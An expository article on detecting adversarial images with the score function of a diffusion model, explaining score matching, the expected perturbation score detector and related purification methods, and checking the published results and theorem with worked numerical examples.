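# Detecting adversarial images with the score function of a diffusion model, and whether a score model transfers between datasets

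## Adversarial images, score functions and diffusion models

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, mislabel it. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Some defences try to detect such images with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used in many image generators. A diffusion model learns the score from a large collection of ordinary pictures. The score is the direction in which an image would have to change to become more probable. Adversarial changes tend to make an image less like the ordinary ones, so the score should show some trace of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report the central experiments on this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*. They also tested a diffusion model trained on one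 collection of photographs against adversarial images from another.

### The detection task

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. A classifier labels one picture of a ship "ship". An attacker then raises some of the picture's numbers by 4 and lowers the others by 4, choosing which to raise and which to lower so that the same classifier labels the result "truck", though a person still sees the same ship.

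A detector checks each image before it reaches the classifier. It computes a single number from the image, and the system rejects the image if that number exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the image goes on to the classifier. Detection is difficult mainly because the detector does not have the original, unaltered image for comparison.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Within that budget, the attacker looks for the image that most increases the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The size of the change is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most 4 steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum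 of all 3,072 squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

The same number does not mean the same strength under the two measures. An attack that moves every value of the ship image by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of 4/255 × √3072, or about 0.87. A Euclidean budget of 4/255 is about 55 times smaller. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by less than a tenth of a 1/255 step, which rounding to whole numbers would erase. Zhang and colleagues quote 4/255 for both kinds of attack. Their Euclidean figure makes most sense as an average per pixel value, but they define the measure as ℓ2 distance, so the two sets of results may not compare attacks of equal strength.

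*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that such small changes are enough mostly because their effects add up across many inputs. If one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. For the ship and a budget of 4/255, that is about 48 times the average weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and with weights of similar size they would typically move the sum by only 0.87 times the average weight. An adversarial perturbation therefore need be no larger than camera noise, but its small changes all push the sum in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph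 by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

Their recipe for choosing the signs is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker also clips the result to the valid range of 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. FGSM is quick and rather crude. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that its design goal was speed and not the smallest possible perturbation. The other attacks that matter here are more patient, and Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe them compactly:

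- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes several smaller FGSM steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, does the same from a random starting point within the budget.
- CW, after Carlini and Wagner, replaces the usual loss with an objective designed to push the image into a chosen wrong category.
- AutoAttack combines several attacks, and researchers use it widely to test how robust a classifier is.

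Zhang and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for five steps of ε/5 each. With BIM, a pixel therefore changes by the full ε only if all five steps push it in the same direction. They also list AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, but it targets only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector and tries to fool both is harder to defend against.

### Density and score

A probability density p(x) gives every possible image x a number, high where ordinary images are common and low where they are rare. The score is the gradient of the log density, ∇ log p(x). It is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the log density changes as each pixel value increases.

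One dimension is enough to see how it behaves. Suppose that the brightness of a certain pixel follows a Gaussian, a bell curve, with mean 120 and standard deviation 20. The score at brightness x is then

−(x − 120) / 20²

At a pixel value of 150, the score is −30/400 = −0.075. The minus sign means that darkening the pixel makes it more typical, and the size means that darkening it by one step raises the density by nearly 8%. At 180 the score is −0.15, twice as large. At 90 it is +0.075, and at 120, where the density peaks, it is zero.

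The density is the more obvious quantity to test, but the score is easier to compute because it does not require a normalising constant. A network can easily assign each image x a positive number q(x), but a density must total one over all possible images, so p(x) = q(x)/Z, where Z is the total of q. For the single pixel, a formula gives Z as about 50. For the ship, even if each of the 3,072 values could only be dark or bright, Z would be a sum over roughly 10^925 images. The score is the gradient of log p(x) = log q(x) − log Z, and since Z is the same for every image, the gradient of log Z is zero. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book-length treatment, adds that if the score is known everywhere, the density can in principle be recovered, up to that constant, by adding up slopes along a path. The score at a single image gives only the slope at that point, not the density.

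### How a diffusion model learns the score

Training a network to output scores requires a target, but nobody knows the true score of natural images. Score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by using only sample images. However, it requires the derivative of every output with respect to the corresponding input, which takes a lot of computation for images. Natural images also occupy such a thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays that their score may be unstable or not exist at all. Adding noise helps with both problems. It spreads the images out so that a score exists everywhere, and it provides a target for training, as Vincent showed in 2011.

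Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later models follow. They rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and add a little Gaussian noise in each of 1,000 steps. There is no need to go through the steps one by one, because the noised image at any timestep t has a closed form:

x_t = γ_t x_0 + σ_t z

Here x_0 is the clean image, z is an array of independent random numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, γ_t scales down the image, and σ_t sets the strength of the noise. The squares of γ_t and σ_t sum to 1. Ho and colleagues increase the variance of the noise added at each step linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which gives the following values.

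| Timestep t | γ_t | σ_t | Noise, in pixel steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.026 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.076 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.170 | 22 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.960 | 122 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 127 |

The attacker's four steps on the ship are thus about as large as the noise at timestep 5, and the noise at timestep 50 is more than five times larger.

Each training step draws a natural image, a timestep t and noise z, and combines them to form x_t. The network predicts z from x_t and t, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Training uses no category labels or adversarial images.

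That such a network has learned the score takes a short argument. Given the clean image x_0, the noised image x_t follows a Gaussian with mean γ_t x_0 and standard deviation σ_t, so its score has the same form as that of the single pixel:

∇ log p(x_t | x_0) = −(x_t − γ_t x_0) / σ_t² = −z / σ_t

The second equality holds because x_t − γ_t x_0 is just σ_t z. This is the score for one known clean image, though, and what one wants is the score of noised images in general. The density of noised images is an average over clean ones, and it follows that its score is the average of −z/σ_t over all the clean images that could have led to x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. A network that minimises squared error also ends up at an average, namely the expected noise given x_t. Hence

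score at timestep t = (predicted noise) / (−σ_t)

A one-pixel example confirms this. Let the clean value be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take γ_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6. The noised value also has mean 0 and variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so its score at x_t = 1 is −1. Noise accounts for 36% of the variance, so the best estimate of σ_t z is 0.36 and the best estimate of z is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6. Dividing this estimate by −σ_t = −0.6 gives the same score, −1.

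The noise-prediction loss is the same as the score-matching loss weighted by σ_t², as an appendix to *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) shows. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) treated time as continuous and brought noise-predicting and score-matching models into one framework. With enough data and a large enough network, the best solution equals the true score at almost every image and timestep. The trained network is the score model. At small timesteps its output approximates the score of the clean images, which is the quantity that matters for a detector. Ho and colleagues gave these timesteps less weight than the likelihood bound they started from would have, because the generated images looked better that way.

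### Cleaning an image or rejecting it

A score model can serve two defences, purification and detection. Purification uses the model to remove the perturbation, for instance by moving the image along the score for a number of steps, and then passes the result to the classifier. Detection accepts or rejects the image without changing it. Zhang and colleagues prefer detection because purification still falls short in accuracy on both natural and adversarial images, whereas a detector leaves accuracy on natural images almost unchanged and can help to identify where attacks come from. The loss on natural images depends on the detection threshold, since any natural image the detector wrongly rejects gets no label. Rejection is also of little use to a system that has to act on every image, such as a self-driving car.

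Zhou and colleagues study another version of the problem, in which they apply a statistical test to a whole batch of incoming images at once, whereas the detector of Zhang and colleagues must classify each image separately.

### The datasets and the measure of success

CIFAR-10 has ten broad categories, including ships, trucks, frogs and horses. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Its commonly used version has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. Classifiers usually take ImageNet images at about 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Zhang and colleagues used a score model from Song and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and one from the Guided Diffusion project for ImageNet. The ImageNet model works at 256 by 256 pixels, which gives each image 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

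They report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image above a random natural one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a detector outputs 1, 2 and 4 for three natural images and 3, 5 and 6 for three adversarial ones, the adversarial image has the higher number in eight of the nine pairs, all except 3 and 4, and the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Zhang and colleagues used 500 natural and 500 adversarial images, which make 250,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9998 means that 50 pairs are in the wrong order.

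AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many harmless images a detector would reject for each attack it stops, which is what a user would notice most. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the threshold rejects 1% of natural images, the detector rejects about ten harmless images for every attack it stops, even if it stops every attack.

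## What the length of the score reveals about a perturbed image

The most direct measure a detector could use is the image's probability density, which should be lower for an attacked image. Calculating it takes a lot of computation with a diffusion model, but little with some older image models.

### Testing the density directly

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each value from all the values before it. For every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it outputs 256 probabilities, one for each whole number from 0 to 255. The probability of the whole image is the product

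p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)

Each factor already sums to one over its 256 options, so there is no normalising constant to compute.

A PixelCNN trained only on unaltered images typically assigned attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of ordinary training and test images. The attacks targeted a separate classifier with a budget of 8/255, and the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

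To turn a likelihood into a decision, Song and colleagues compare it with the likelihoods of the training images. If T of the N training images have a likelihood no higher than that of the new image, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image that outranks only 499 of them gets a p-value of 500/50,001, or about 1%. Natural images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the CIFAR-10 test images nearly did. A system that rejects every image with a p-value below 1% should therefore have a false positive rate of about 1% on natural images, which an AUROC does not show.

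The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM and BIM. CW, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, also shifted the p-values noticeably. Random noise of up to 8 steps per value did too, although it reduces the classifier's accuracy far less. A low density is therefore a sign that something has disturbed the image, but the cause may be a poor camera rather than an attack.

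PixelDefend also purifies the image by going through it in the same order and replacing each value with the most probable one within a small distance. Under the strongest attack tested, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70%. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) note in *PurSAMERE* that attacks designed with knowledge of the purifier later cut its accuracy significantly. That result doesn't show how well the p-value test would withstand similar attacks.

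### A stopping rule for purification

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) uses the score instead of the density. The method first adds Gaussian noise that is larger than the attacker's changes, then moves the image along its score in repeated steps. Related earlier purifiers typically needed more than 1,000 small random steps per image.

The step size comes from treating the density near the image as a Gaussian. The length of a Gaussian's score is proportional to the distance from its centre, as it was for the single pixel with mean 120. Each step is sized to shorten the score by 5%, so about 14 steps should halve it. The procedure stops when the length of the score falls below a threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

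The length of the score vector, usually called the score norm, is its Euclidean length. The stopping rule uses it to gauge how much disturbance is left in the image. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues had found that natural images usually have smaller score norms than adversarial ones throughout purification. This suggests a detector that needs no purification and instead measures the norm once, rejecting the image if it is too large.

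Zhang and colleagues computed score lengths at timesteps up to 50 for a random sample of natural ImageNet images and images attacked with FGSM at a budget of only 1/255. At each timestep, most natural images had shorter scores than the adversarial ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

### Why a small change can lengthen the score

Two artificial Gaussian examples help show when a change of a few steps per pixel affects the score.

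Inside a diffusion model, pixel values run from −1 to 1, so one step out of 255 is 2/255. The attacker's four steps on the ship therefore change each of the 3,072 values by 8/255, or about 0.031. The squared length of the whole change is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.0.

Suppose first that natural images vary equally in all directions around an average image, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score then points toward the average image, and its length is the distance to that image divided by 0.25. The squared distance of a natural image from the average is about 3,072 × 0.25 = 768, with a standard deviation of about 20 across images. The attack adds about 3 to this squared distance. A detector that used the length of the score would therefore rank an adversarial image above a natural one with a probability of about 0.54, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

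Natural images vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a pattern of changes across the whole image. One direction is brightening every pixel together, and images vary a lot along it because some scenes are bright and others dark. They hardly vary along the direction that makes alternate pixels lighter and darker, like a fine chessboard, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

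In the second example, 200 directions keep the standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 2,872 have a standard deviation of only 0.01, slightly more than one step out of 255. The diffusion model estimates the score of noised images, so the noise variance σ_t² adds to the natural variance. At timestep 5, σ_t² is about 0.0007, so the total variance in each narrow direction is 0.0001 + 0.0007 = 0.0008. The score's entry in each direction is the image's deviation from the average in that direction, divided by the total variance.

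In a narrow direction, a natural image has a squared deviation of about 0.0001, so its squared score there is about 0.0001/0.0008², or 156. The squared scores in all 2,872 narrow directions add up to about 450,000, while the 200 broad directions contribute only about 800. The attack adds (8/255)², or about 0.00098, to the squared deviation in each direction, which raises it from 0.0001 to about 0.00108 in a narrow direction. The squared length of the score therefore rises nearly elevenfold, from about 450,000 to about 4.9 million. Natural images in this example differ from one another in squared length by less than 3%, so the detector would separate them from attacked images almost perfectly.

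The same change is undetectable from the score's length in the first example and easy to detect in the second. A perturbation is easier to detect when more of it lies along directions in which natural images hardly vary. If the attacker confined the whole change to the 200 broad directions, it would add only about 50 to the 450,000.

The example spreads the change evenly over all directions, as random noise would on average, so harmless noise of the same size would lengthen the score just as much. This fits the PixelDefend results for density. The length of the score does not depend on the classifier, so it does not show whether a change flips the label.

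### Choosing the timestep

Zhang and colleagues used the length of a single score as a baseline detector, called S-N for score norm. It runs the score model on the image at a chosen timestep and measures the length of the output. They tested several timesteps against the Euclidean version of FGSM with a budget of 4/255. The noise figures in the table follow from the schedule of Ho and colleagues, and the ratios are calculated by treating the budget as an average change of four steps per pixel value.

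| Timestep t | σ_t | Noise, in steps out of 255 | Noise relative to the perturbation | AUROC of S-N, CIFAR-10 | AUROC of S-N, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9508 | 0.4794 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.9792 | 0.5298 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.9885 | 0.7168 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.9860 | 0.8528 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0.9768 | 0.8830 |
| 50 | 0.170 | 22 | 5.4 | 0.7590 | 0.7309 |
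| 100 | 0.32 | 41 | 10 | 0.6218 | 0.5964 |

On CIFAR-10, S-N does best at timestep 5, where the assumed noise is about as large as the perturbation. It does nearly as well at timesteps from 2 to 20, then gets worse quickly. At timestep 1,000 its AUROC is 0.5144, close to chance. On ImageNet the best timestep is 20, where the noise is more than twice as large as the perturbation, and the peak is lower and narrower. Using timestep 5 on ImageNet would give an AUROC of 0.7168 instead of 0.8830.

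The second Gaussian example explains the decline at high timesteps. As σ_t² grows, it becomes much larger than the difference in variance between narrow and broad directions. The score entries in the narrow directions shrink until most of the total length comes from ordinary variation between scenes in the broad directions. In the example, the attack multiplies the squared length by about 11 at timestep 5, by 4 at timestep 50, by 1.5 at timestep 100 and by 1.1 at timestep 200.

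This does not explain the poor results at timestep 1, since a perfect score would still show the elevenfold rise there. A trained network has to pick out noise of about one step, which is roughly the size of the fine grain and compression artefacts in many ordinary photographs. The amount of grain and artefacts varies between images, which may hide the perturbation. This variation could also explain part of the difference between the datasets, because shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels averages away much of its grain, while an ImageNet picture keeps more of it.

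The example is too optimistic. Even with a fourfold rise at timestep 50, it would still separate the two groups almost perfectly, whereas S-N put about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pairs in the wrong order. Real photographs vary far more in how much fine detail they contain than the images in the example do.

S-N also uses the score model in an unusual way. The network was trained on noised images, but S-N gives it an image without added noise, along with a timestep that corresponds to noise of, say, three or four intensity levels per value. The network should detect little noise in a natural image, but in an adversarial image it should detect the perturbation, which resembles noise.

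In the second example, compared with a properly noised image, a natural image without added noise has a squared score about one eighth as large, and the adversarial image has one about a third larger. If the detector added the noise, the attack would raise the squared score about 2.2-fold instead of elevenfold. Leaving the noise out therefore increases the contrast, but it gives the network a kind of input it was not trained on, so its output is not guaranteed to be close to the true score.

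A more recent test without this shortcut gave a much weaker result. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) study a detector that combines the score with the sensitivity of the classifier. To see what each part contributes, they also tested the length of the score alone, computed on noised images. Its average AUROC on adversarial CIFAR-10 images was 0.5337, compared with 0.9885 for S-N at its best timestep.

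The two experiments differ in more than the added noise. Kozyra and Reinert used another classifier and averaged over ten attack settings, including some with a budget of only 2/255 and some that took 50 steps, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Still, the gap is large enough that the high CIFAR-10 figures for S-N shouldn't count as a general property of score length. They hold for a particular way of computing the length and a timestep that suits the attack.

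Zhang and colleagues report results across the full range of timesteps for only one attack at one budget, so it is unclear how far the best timestep moves when the perturbation is smaller. A defender would not normally know the attacker's budget in advance. Kozyra and Reinert also varied the timestep, but for a different task, marking defects in industrial inspection photographs. At higher timesteps, their method was worse overall at ranking defective pixels above sound ones, but the pixels it marked most strongly were more often real defects. Raising the timestep smooths away fine detail that a low one preserves, so even in that task the best choice depends on what the user wants from the detector.

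### Short scores on improbable images

The length of a score is only loosely related to density, so a short score does not always mean that an image is probable, or a long one that it is improbable.

The length of the score depends on how steeply the density falls as well as on how far the image is from typical. If one pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 20 and another's has a standard deviation of 5, a brightness one standard deviation above the mean is equally typical for both. But the score has length 20/20² = 0.05 for the first and 5/5² = 0.2 for the second, which is four times as long. Two natural photographs can differ in the same way, for instance one of a smooth sky and one of a gravel path. This adds to the overlap between the score lengths of natural and adversarial images.

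The score is also zero wherever the density is flat, including at its low points. Suppose a pixel's brightness is clustered equally around 60 and 180, with a standard deviation of 20 in each cluster. At 120, halfway between, the density is about 45 times lower than at either peak, but the score is zero because the pulls towards 60 and 180 cancel out. In an image with thousands of values, the density can also be flat at a saddle point, which is a peak along some directions and a valley along others.

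Hoang and colleagues raise this problem for purifiers that follow the score uphill. Such a purifier moves toward a point where the score is zero, but that point may be a saddle point or a place where the trained network wrongly outputs zero. A detector that measures the score's length has the same weakness, because it would pass any image at such a point.

They propose a different quantity: the squared error in the noise that the score model predicts for the image, averaged over many draws of noise. With a little algebra, one can show that for weak noise of standard deviation σ this error is approximately

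d + σ² × (squared length of the score + 2 × sum of the score's slopes)

where d is the number of pixel values, and each slope is the rate at which one entry of the score changes as its own pixel value increases. The slopes make the difference. In the example with two clusters, the score is practically zero at 60 and exactly zero at 120, but its slope is −0.0025 at the peak and +0.02 in the valley. The error is therefore lower at the peak, as it should be. Hoang and colleagues use this quantity to purify images and not to detect attacks, though they observe that within a small neighbourhood the part that depends on the image is typically smaller for ordinary inputs than for adversarial ones.

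An image with a zero score may not be natural, even if it lies at a peak of the density. In the first Gaussian example, the density is highest at the average image, which for real photographs would be a grey blur. Natural images in that example have scores of length about 111, and almost none are close to zero. A detector that rejected only images with long scores would therefore accept the blur.

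Kozyra and Reinert have evidence that this happens with real pictures too. They tested the length-only version of their detector on images from other datasets, including house numbers, textures and interior scenes. Its AUROC was 0.4452, so on average it ranked these images as slightly more normal than CIFAR-10's own. House numbers are surely not more typical of CIFAR-10 than its frogs and ships, but they may be smoother, with less fine detail for the score model to treat as noise. On CIFAR-10 images that had been blurred, fogged or otherwise degraded, the same detector reached 0.6364, somewhat better than on adversarial images.

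Their complete method does better on adversarial images, with an average AUROC of 0.6144. It relies mainly on the product of the score and the classifier's gradient, which is large when the score points in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. The length of the score contains no information about its direction.

Finally, the length of an image's score is meaningful only when compared with the lengths that the same model produces for natural images at the same timestep and resolution. The length is not a probability, since it has no upper limit and does not add up to one over all images. It also changes with the units. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from −1 to 1, every entry of the score becomes 127.5 times smaller, although the images are the same. A larger image has more entries and so tends to have a longer score.

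### Setting the purification noise for each image

The length can still be useful for a less demanding job than detection, which is choosing how much noise to add when purifying an image. Most diffusion-based purifiers add the same amount of noise to every image to drown out any perturbation, then remove it with the diffusion model. DiffPure, for example, adds noise up to timestep 100 on CIFAR-10. That is too much for some images and too little for others. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a dog that the classifier labels "frog" after purification from timestep 100 and "dog" after purification from timestep 60.

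Their method, SSNI, sets the amount of noise according to the length of the image's score. They first checked on a batch of CIFAR-10 images that the length grows with the attacker's budget, from no attack up to 8/255. This goes a step further than a difference between natural and adversarial images, since it suggests that the length also reflects how strong the perturbation is. The main version of SSNI then computes the timestep as

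t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(L − μ)/τ))

Here t* is the fixed timestep of the original purifier, L is the length of the image's score, μ is the mean length over 5,000 natural images, and τ, set to 20 on CIFAR-10, controls how gradually the noise increases with L. The constant b allows the result to exceed t*. With t* = 100 and b = 0, an image with an average score length gets noise up to timestep 50, and one whose score length is 40 above average gets noise up to about timestep 88.

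Sun and colleagues tried this with the length of a single score and with the length of an average of scores over many noise levels (Zhang and colleagues' EPS). They tested both with three existing purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images, under a PGD attack that takes the whole defence into account, with a budget of 8/255. Each cell below gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first for natural images and then for adversarial ones.

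| Purifier | Same noise for all images | Noise set by a single score | Noise set by averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.71 / 47.98 | 92.84 / 47.20 | 93.29 / 48.63 |
| GDMP | 92.45 / 36.72 | 93.42 / 34.24 | 94.08 / 40.95 |
| GNS | 90.10 / 56.05 | 93.55 / 55.47 | 93.55 / 56.45 |

Even a single score improves accuracy on natural images with all three purifiers, because most of these images now get less noise. On adversarial images, a single score slightly lowers accuracy, while the averaged scores slightly raise it. Except with GDMP, these differences are tiny. One image out of 512 is 0.2 percentage points, so the loss with DiffPure is about four images, and repeated runs varied by a similar amount.

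Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to a single score's sensitivity to the noise level used to compute it. The best level varies from image to image and can't be known before seeing how the image responds. Their explanation matches the timestep results for S-N, but the two papers are not fully independent because Feng Liu is an author of both.

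## Averaging the score over many noise levels

Zhang and colleagues deal with this sensitivity by using many noise levels instead of one. They add noise of different strengths to copies of the same image, compute a score for each copy, and average the scores. They call the average the expected perturbation score, or EPS. "Perturbation" here means the noise the defender adds, not the attacker's change.

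### Computing the EPS of one image

The EPS of an image x is

S(x) = average over t from 0 to T of ∇ log p_t(x_t)

Here x_t is a copy of the image noised to timestep t, p_t is the density of natural images noised to the same level, and T is the last timestep in the average. Zhang and colleagues write T* for the value they settled on, which is 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, the computation goes as follows:

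1. Draw random noise z and form the noised copy x_t = γ_t x + σ_t z, starting with t = 1.
2. Give x_t and t to the score model and convert its output into a score, a vector with 3,072 entries.
3. Do the same for t = 2, 3 and so on up to 20.
4. Add up the 20 vectors entry by entry and divide by 20.

The EPS has the same shape as the image. The detector EPS-N uses only its length and rejects the image if the EPS is too long.

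The division by −σ_t in step 2 makes the scores at early timesteps much longer than those at late ones. It multiplies the length of the predicted noise by about 38 at timestep 5, 6 at timestep 50 and 1 at timestep 1,000. *TASER* (2026), a method for training classifiers, uses the same division with a CIFAR-10 diffusion model at timestep 50.

EPS-N averages the score vectors from different timesteps before it measures the length. Suppose one entry of the score is +12 at one timestep because the added noise darkened the pixel, and −8 at the next because the noise brightened it, giving an average of +2. If the noise is drawn afresh each time, its effects mostly cancel out, whereas a perturbation present in every copy pushes the entry in the same direction each time.

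The paper's formal definition has x where the formula above has x_t, so it evaluates the score at the image without added noise. The pseudocode and the authors' slides evaluate it at noised copies. The difference affects the theory and one of the experiments below.

Each additional timestep requires another run of the score model. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, the full detector took 0.043 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 20 timesteps and 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image with 50.

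### What Theorem 1 predicts

Zhang and colleagues support the EPS with a theorem about an artificial case. They assume that natural images follow a Gaussian with mean μ and the same standard deviation σ_x in every direction, like the first Gaussian example in the previous section. An adversarial image is a natural image plus a fixed perturbation, written δ here. The theorem makes three claims:

- The EPS of natural images is Gaussian with mean zero.
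- The EPS of adversarial images has the same spread, but its mean is shifted in the direction opposite to δ.
- The EPSs of two natural images therefore tend to be closer to each other than those of a natural and an adversarial image.

The derivation is short. Noising scales the image by γ_t and adds noise of variance σ_t², so the noised images have mean γ_t μ and variance

v_t = γ_t² σ_x² + σ_t²

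The score at x_t is −(x_t − γ_t μ)/v_t, as for any Gaussian. Substituting x_t = γ_t x + σ_t z gives

score at timestep t = −(γ_t / v_t)(x − μ) − (σ_t / v_t) z

If the attacker replaces x with x + δ, the score changes by −(γ_t / v_t) δ, so the EPS changes by −δ times the average of γ_t / v_t.

The theorem has 1/v_t where it should have γ_t / v_t. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues add δ to the image after noising, but the attacker adds it before the detector scales the image down. Their expression would be correct for a detector that gave the image to the score model without scaling it or adding noise, as in the formal definition.

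How much this matters depends on T. The CIFAR-10 score model of Song and colleagues increases the noise continuously, and *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) lists the constants of its schedule. With τ = t/1,000, they give

γ_t² = exp(−0.1τ − 9.95τ²), σ_t² = 1 − γ_t²

These noise levels are nearly the same as those of Ho and colleagues. At T = 20, γ_t is so close to 1 that the missing factor changes the predicted shift by only about 0.1%. With σ_x = 0.5 and T = 1,000, the theorem gives a shift of 1.52 δ, but the corrected shift is 0.85 δ. The error is largest at the last timestep, where the theorem gives a shift of δ. At that timestep, the noised image keeps only 0.6% of the original's contrast, so the true shift is about 0.006 δ.

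The paper also attributes the decline of the shift at later timesteps to an increase in both γ_t and σ_t, but γ_t decreases. The conclusion still holds for pixel values between −1 and 1, whose standard deviation cannot exceed 1, because v_t then rises towards 1 as the proportion of noise increases.

The variance in the theorem needs a correction as well. Zhang and colleagues use the average of 1/v_t, which is the average variance of the individual scores. An average of several quantities usually varies less than the quantities themselves, because some of their fluctuations cancel out. The correct variance of each EPS entry has two parts. The differences between natural images contribute

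σ_x² × (average of γ_t / v_t)²

The added noise contributes one of the following, depending on how the detector draws it:

- (average of σ_t² / v_t²) / T, if it draws new noise at each timestep
- (average of σ_t / v_t)², if it uses the same noise array at every timestep

With σ_x = 0.5 and T = 20, the total is 3.94 with new noise and 3.97 with reused noise, and the theorem also gives 3.97. The three values are close because the differences between images are far larger than the added noise.

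### How small the predicted shift is

With σ_x = 0.5 and T = 20, γ_t / v_t averages about 3.97. The attacker's four steps, which equal 0.031 on the model's scale, therefore shift each entry of the EPS by 0.031 × 3.97, or about 0.12. The same entry has a standard deviation of about 2 across natural images.

Summing all 3,072 entries does not help EPS-N much. The squared length of a natural image's EPS is about 12,100, with a standard deviation of about 310, and the attack adds only about 48. The resulting AUROC is 0.54, the same as for a single score in the earlier example. Natural images do lie closer to one another, as claimed, but the effect is equally weak. The squared distance between EPSs averages about 24,200 for two natural images and only about 48, or 0.2%, more for a natural and an adversarial image.

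A detector that knew the pattern of the perturbation in advance could do much better. Along that pattern, the shift is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of natural images, which would give an AUROC of 0.993. The theorem treats δ as a fixed vector, but a real attacker computes a new pattern for each image.

The theorem also doesn't explain why an average should beat a single score. Once the noise has averaged out, the EPS in this example is −(x − μ) times a constant. Changing T changes only that constant, which rescales the EPS of every image equally and leaves their order the same. The theorem correctly predicts that the EPS shifts opposite to the perturbation and that late timesteps contribute little. But under its assumption, detection would be close to chance, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.9916 for EPS-N on CIFAR-10 at this budget.

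The earlier example with broad and narrow directions, where the attack stands out in the narrow ones, is closer to the measured result. In that example, the attack multiplies the squared length of the EPS by about 8 if the detector draws new noise at each of the 20 timesteps, but by only 2.3 if it reuses the same noise. Applying the theorem's variance to each direction separately would give a factor of about 2.

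Even the eightfold rise is smaller than the elevenfold rise for a single score at timestep 5 without added noise. In this example too, averaging adds no information about the attack. Averaging helps because it removes most of the added noise and makes the choice of timestep less important.

### Results for different last timesteps

Zhang and colleagues measured the AUROC of EPS-N at several values of T, with the same attack they used to test single scores, the Euclidean version of FGSM with a budget of 4/255. They tested ImageNet only up to T = 100.

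| Last timestep T | EPS-N, CIFAR-10 | EPS-N, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2346 | 0.2246 |
| 2 | 0.4454 | 0.2466 |
| 5 | 0.8018 | 0.4369 |
| 10 | 0.9526 | 0.6215 |
| 20 | 0.9916 | 0.7484 |
| 50 | 0.9915 | 0.8191 |
| 100 | 0.9889 | 0.8190 |
| 200 | 0.9814 | – |
| 500 | 0.9705 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.9671 | – |

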